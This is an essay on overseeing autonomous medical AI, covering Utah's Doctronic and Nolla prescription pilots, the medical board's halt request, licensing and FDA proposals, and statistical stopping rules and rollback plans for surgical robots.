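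Three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But it also had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the status page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In June the state told Reason that it was exploring the use of outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing Doctronic's figures by November.

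### What the program cannot see

A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her latest blood tests or her doctor's notes. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, warn that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient's kidneys have started to fail and she doesn't know it, the program can ask every question on its list and still renew a drug that has become dangerous for her.

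In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Officials pointed out that doctors often approve batches of renewals without much individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill based on pharmacy records alone. They recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent of adults in Utah by one estimate.

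The comparison with ordinary care is fair, since many renewals by humans are also careless. But the officials concede that missing records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the program's main purpose. Their claim that its drug list leaves out medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring is also hard to accept. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant.

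The officials proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs. They wanted to take flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, off the list, and to require questions about bleeding before every renewal of certain blood thinners and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. They also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service disclaiming liability for malpractice. AP later reported that several drugs had come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

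### The medical board's request for a halt

Utah's medical board learned about the Doctronic programme only after it had launched. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

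The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, that each phase had to be consistently safe before the next could start, and that they could change or cancel the programme at any time.

In the first phase, a doctor approves prescriptions before they go out, which is a good reason not to halt it. That offers no reassurance about the second phase, when the doctor looks only afterwards. The American College of Physicians raised this concern in a letter to the board about AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor's review at the time. The agreement also lists what the company must measure, such as how often the AI agrees with doctors, but sets no minimum score, so nobody outside the state office can tell in advance which results would stop the programme. KUER's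 *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen until patients died. A written stopping rule would have addressed his fear better than a general power to cancel.

The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla met the board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its prescriptions. Nolla's agreement also has the pass marks that Doctronic's lacks, so the state seems to have learned from the dispute.

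### Should an AI have to earn a licence?

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. In his view, Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch. He compares the current situation to the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards agreed on national standards for doctors.

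Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours the technology. A licence could protect patients or simply give companies permission to sell, depending on how hard it is to get. It would be most useful if it covered one version of the software for one task. A doctor's licence can be broad because we can infer a lot about her other abilities from her training, but a program that is excellent at renewing prescriptions might not detect that the person answering its questions is confused.

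John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine on its own. HealthDay reports that he told the Los Angeles Times that any AI doing so should have to meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he doubts it can. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes such opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping this work, and companies have one in taking it over, so the results of a good trial should count for more than either side's predictions.

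It is also unclear who has the authority to set the test. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives consider their program part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state control, while some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority. The executives wouldn't tell AP whether they had sought the agency's permission. Utah can't resolve this by agreement, because it can waive only its own rules. If a court accepted the company's view, the FDA might struggle to regulate such programs at all.

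### The FDA's proposal to test AI like a clinician

In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper does not bind the agency, according to Mondaq's summary, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA suggests judging risk by what the device does, from providing information to acting entirely alone, and by how badly a patient could be harmed if someone relied on a wrong output.

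If Nolla's app prescribed without review, it would rank high on the first axis but fairly low on the second, because the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling. A program that renewed blood thinners by itself would rank high on both, as would an autonomous surgical robot. The two axes therefore support different schedules for the two Utah companies, and probably for different drugs on Doctronic's list.

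Nobody can test every sentence that a patient might type into a chatbot, so the FDA is considering an approach based on how clinicians train and qualify. A device would first go through benchmarking, which tests its medical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to handle unfamiliar cases. It would then need clinical confirmation that it works in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean running it on old records or silently beside clinicians, testing it with actors playing patients, or conducting a randomised trial.

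The comparison with clinicians is useful because it tests whole cases rather than isolated questions. But software may lack abilities that medical examiners assume people have, so clinical confirmation matters more than benchmarking.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for acne cream, since a bad reaction usually appears early and the patient can stop using the product. It would work poorly for gallbladder surgery, because a narrowed bile duct may take months to appear and the operation cannot be reversed.

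### Counting harms after release

Once a robot is in use, hospitals can compare the number of patients it harms with the number they expected, which is the sum of the individual patients' risks. In the earlier example, the robot injured 2 per cent of patients with scarring and about 0.11 per cent of the others. If it operates on 100 patients with scarring and 900 without, hospitals should expect about three injuries, two among the patients with scarring and one among the others. If none of the 1,000 patients had scarring, three injuries would be almost three times the expected number.

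A stopping rule sets the number of injuries at which hospitals take control back from a robot. Suppose a robot's expected injury rate is 0.1 per cent and hospitals count injuries in blocks of 1,000 operations. The table compares three possible rules, assuming injuries are independent.

| Pause after | Chance of pausing a robot that still injures 0.1% | Chance of pausing one that now injures 0.3% | Average operations before a fault that injures 5% triggers a pause |
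|---|---|---|---|
| 3 injuries | 8% | 58% | 60 |
| 4 injuries | 1.9% | 35% | 80 |
| 5 injuries | 0.4% | 18% | 100 |

In a country with 100,000 operations a year, pausing after four injuries in a block of 1,000 operations would stop a good robot about twice a year. Detecting that the injury rate had tripled would take about 2,800 operations, or ten days. A hospital with 500 operations a year would need more than five years to detect this alone, so hospitals have to pool their results. Continuously checking the most recent 1,000 operations would usually be faster than using separate blocks, but would cause more false alarms.

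These calculations assume that hospitals learn of an injury immediately. If they take five days to learn of it, the country will perform about 1,370 more operations, and a fault that injures 5 per cent of patients will injure nearly 70 people. Installing each update at a twentieth of the hospitals first would reduce the number injured to three or four. Hospitals can also watch for signs that appear sooner, such as surgeons having to take over more often.

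Harm from a prescription is much harder to count. A patient who bleeds internally three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know a program was involved. Doctronic must report only the bad outcomes it learns of, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients should find more problems. For riskier drugs, the state could compare a list of renewals with hospital admissions.

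After a substantial software update, the affected functions should return to an earlier stage. Mondaq notes a particular difficulty with devices built on another company's AI model, which that company might change on its own initiative. A contract should require notice of such changes, and the device maker should regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases in case notice doesn't come. Doctronic's agreement provides for training the program on patients' outcomes, but doesn't restart the count of reviewed patients when the program changes.

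New kinds of patients or drugs need the same staged handover. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes if the current programme proves safe. Its record on tablets would be little help in judging whether it could detect a problem with injections, so doctors should approve those renewals individually at first.

### Who can withdraw the robot?

A surgeon in the room can stop one operation, a hospital can withdraw its own robots, and a manufacturer or regulator can disable a faulty version everywhere. The manufacturer and the hospital may lose money while a robot is idle, so someone without a financial stake should also be able to stop it. In Utah, either the state office or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason.

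Withdrawing the program would cause fairly little disruption, since patients could return to their doctors and many could get an emergency refill from a pharmacist in the meantime. Withdrawing a surgical robot would be more disruptive if robots had replaced most of the surgeons. Suppose a region performs about 192 gallbladder operations a week (10,000 a year), and its surgeons still do about 19 of them (1,000 a year). If the robot stops and a tenth of the operations are urgent, the surgeons can just about handle the urgent ones, but about 173 other patients will join the waiting list every week.

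Whether to stop the robot completely depends on how dangerous it has become. In the surgeon's sheet for the patient with gallstones, each extra week of waiting led to four emergency admissions per 1,000 patients, so a four-week pause would cause about 16. If a fault makes the robot injure the bile duct in 5 per cent of patients, it would injure 50 of those 1,000, and the region should stop it at once. If the rate has risen only from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, stopping would prevent two injuries per 1,000 but cause about 16 emergency admissions. The region might then keep the robot working under closer supervision while engineers investigate.

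If a software update makes a robot faulty, the best replacement may be the same robot running the previous version, provided the manufacturer has kept that version ready to install. Reverting won't help if the earlier version has the same fault. The region therefore needs to keep enough practising surgeons at all times to cover urgent operations, because it can't train new ones during a four-week pause. When the robot returns, a surgeon should again approve its decisions until the new results are good enough to let it work alone.
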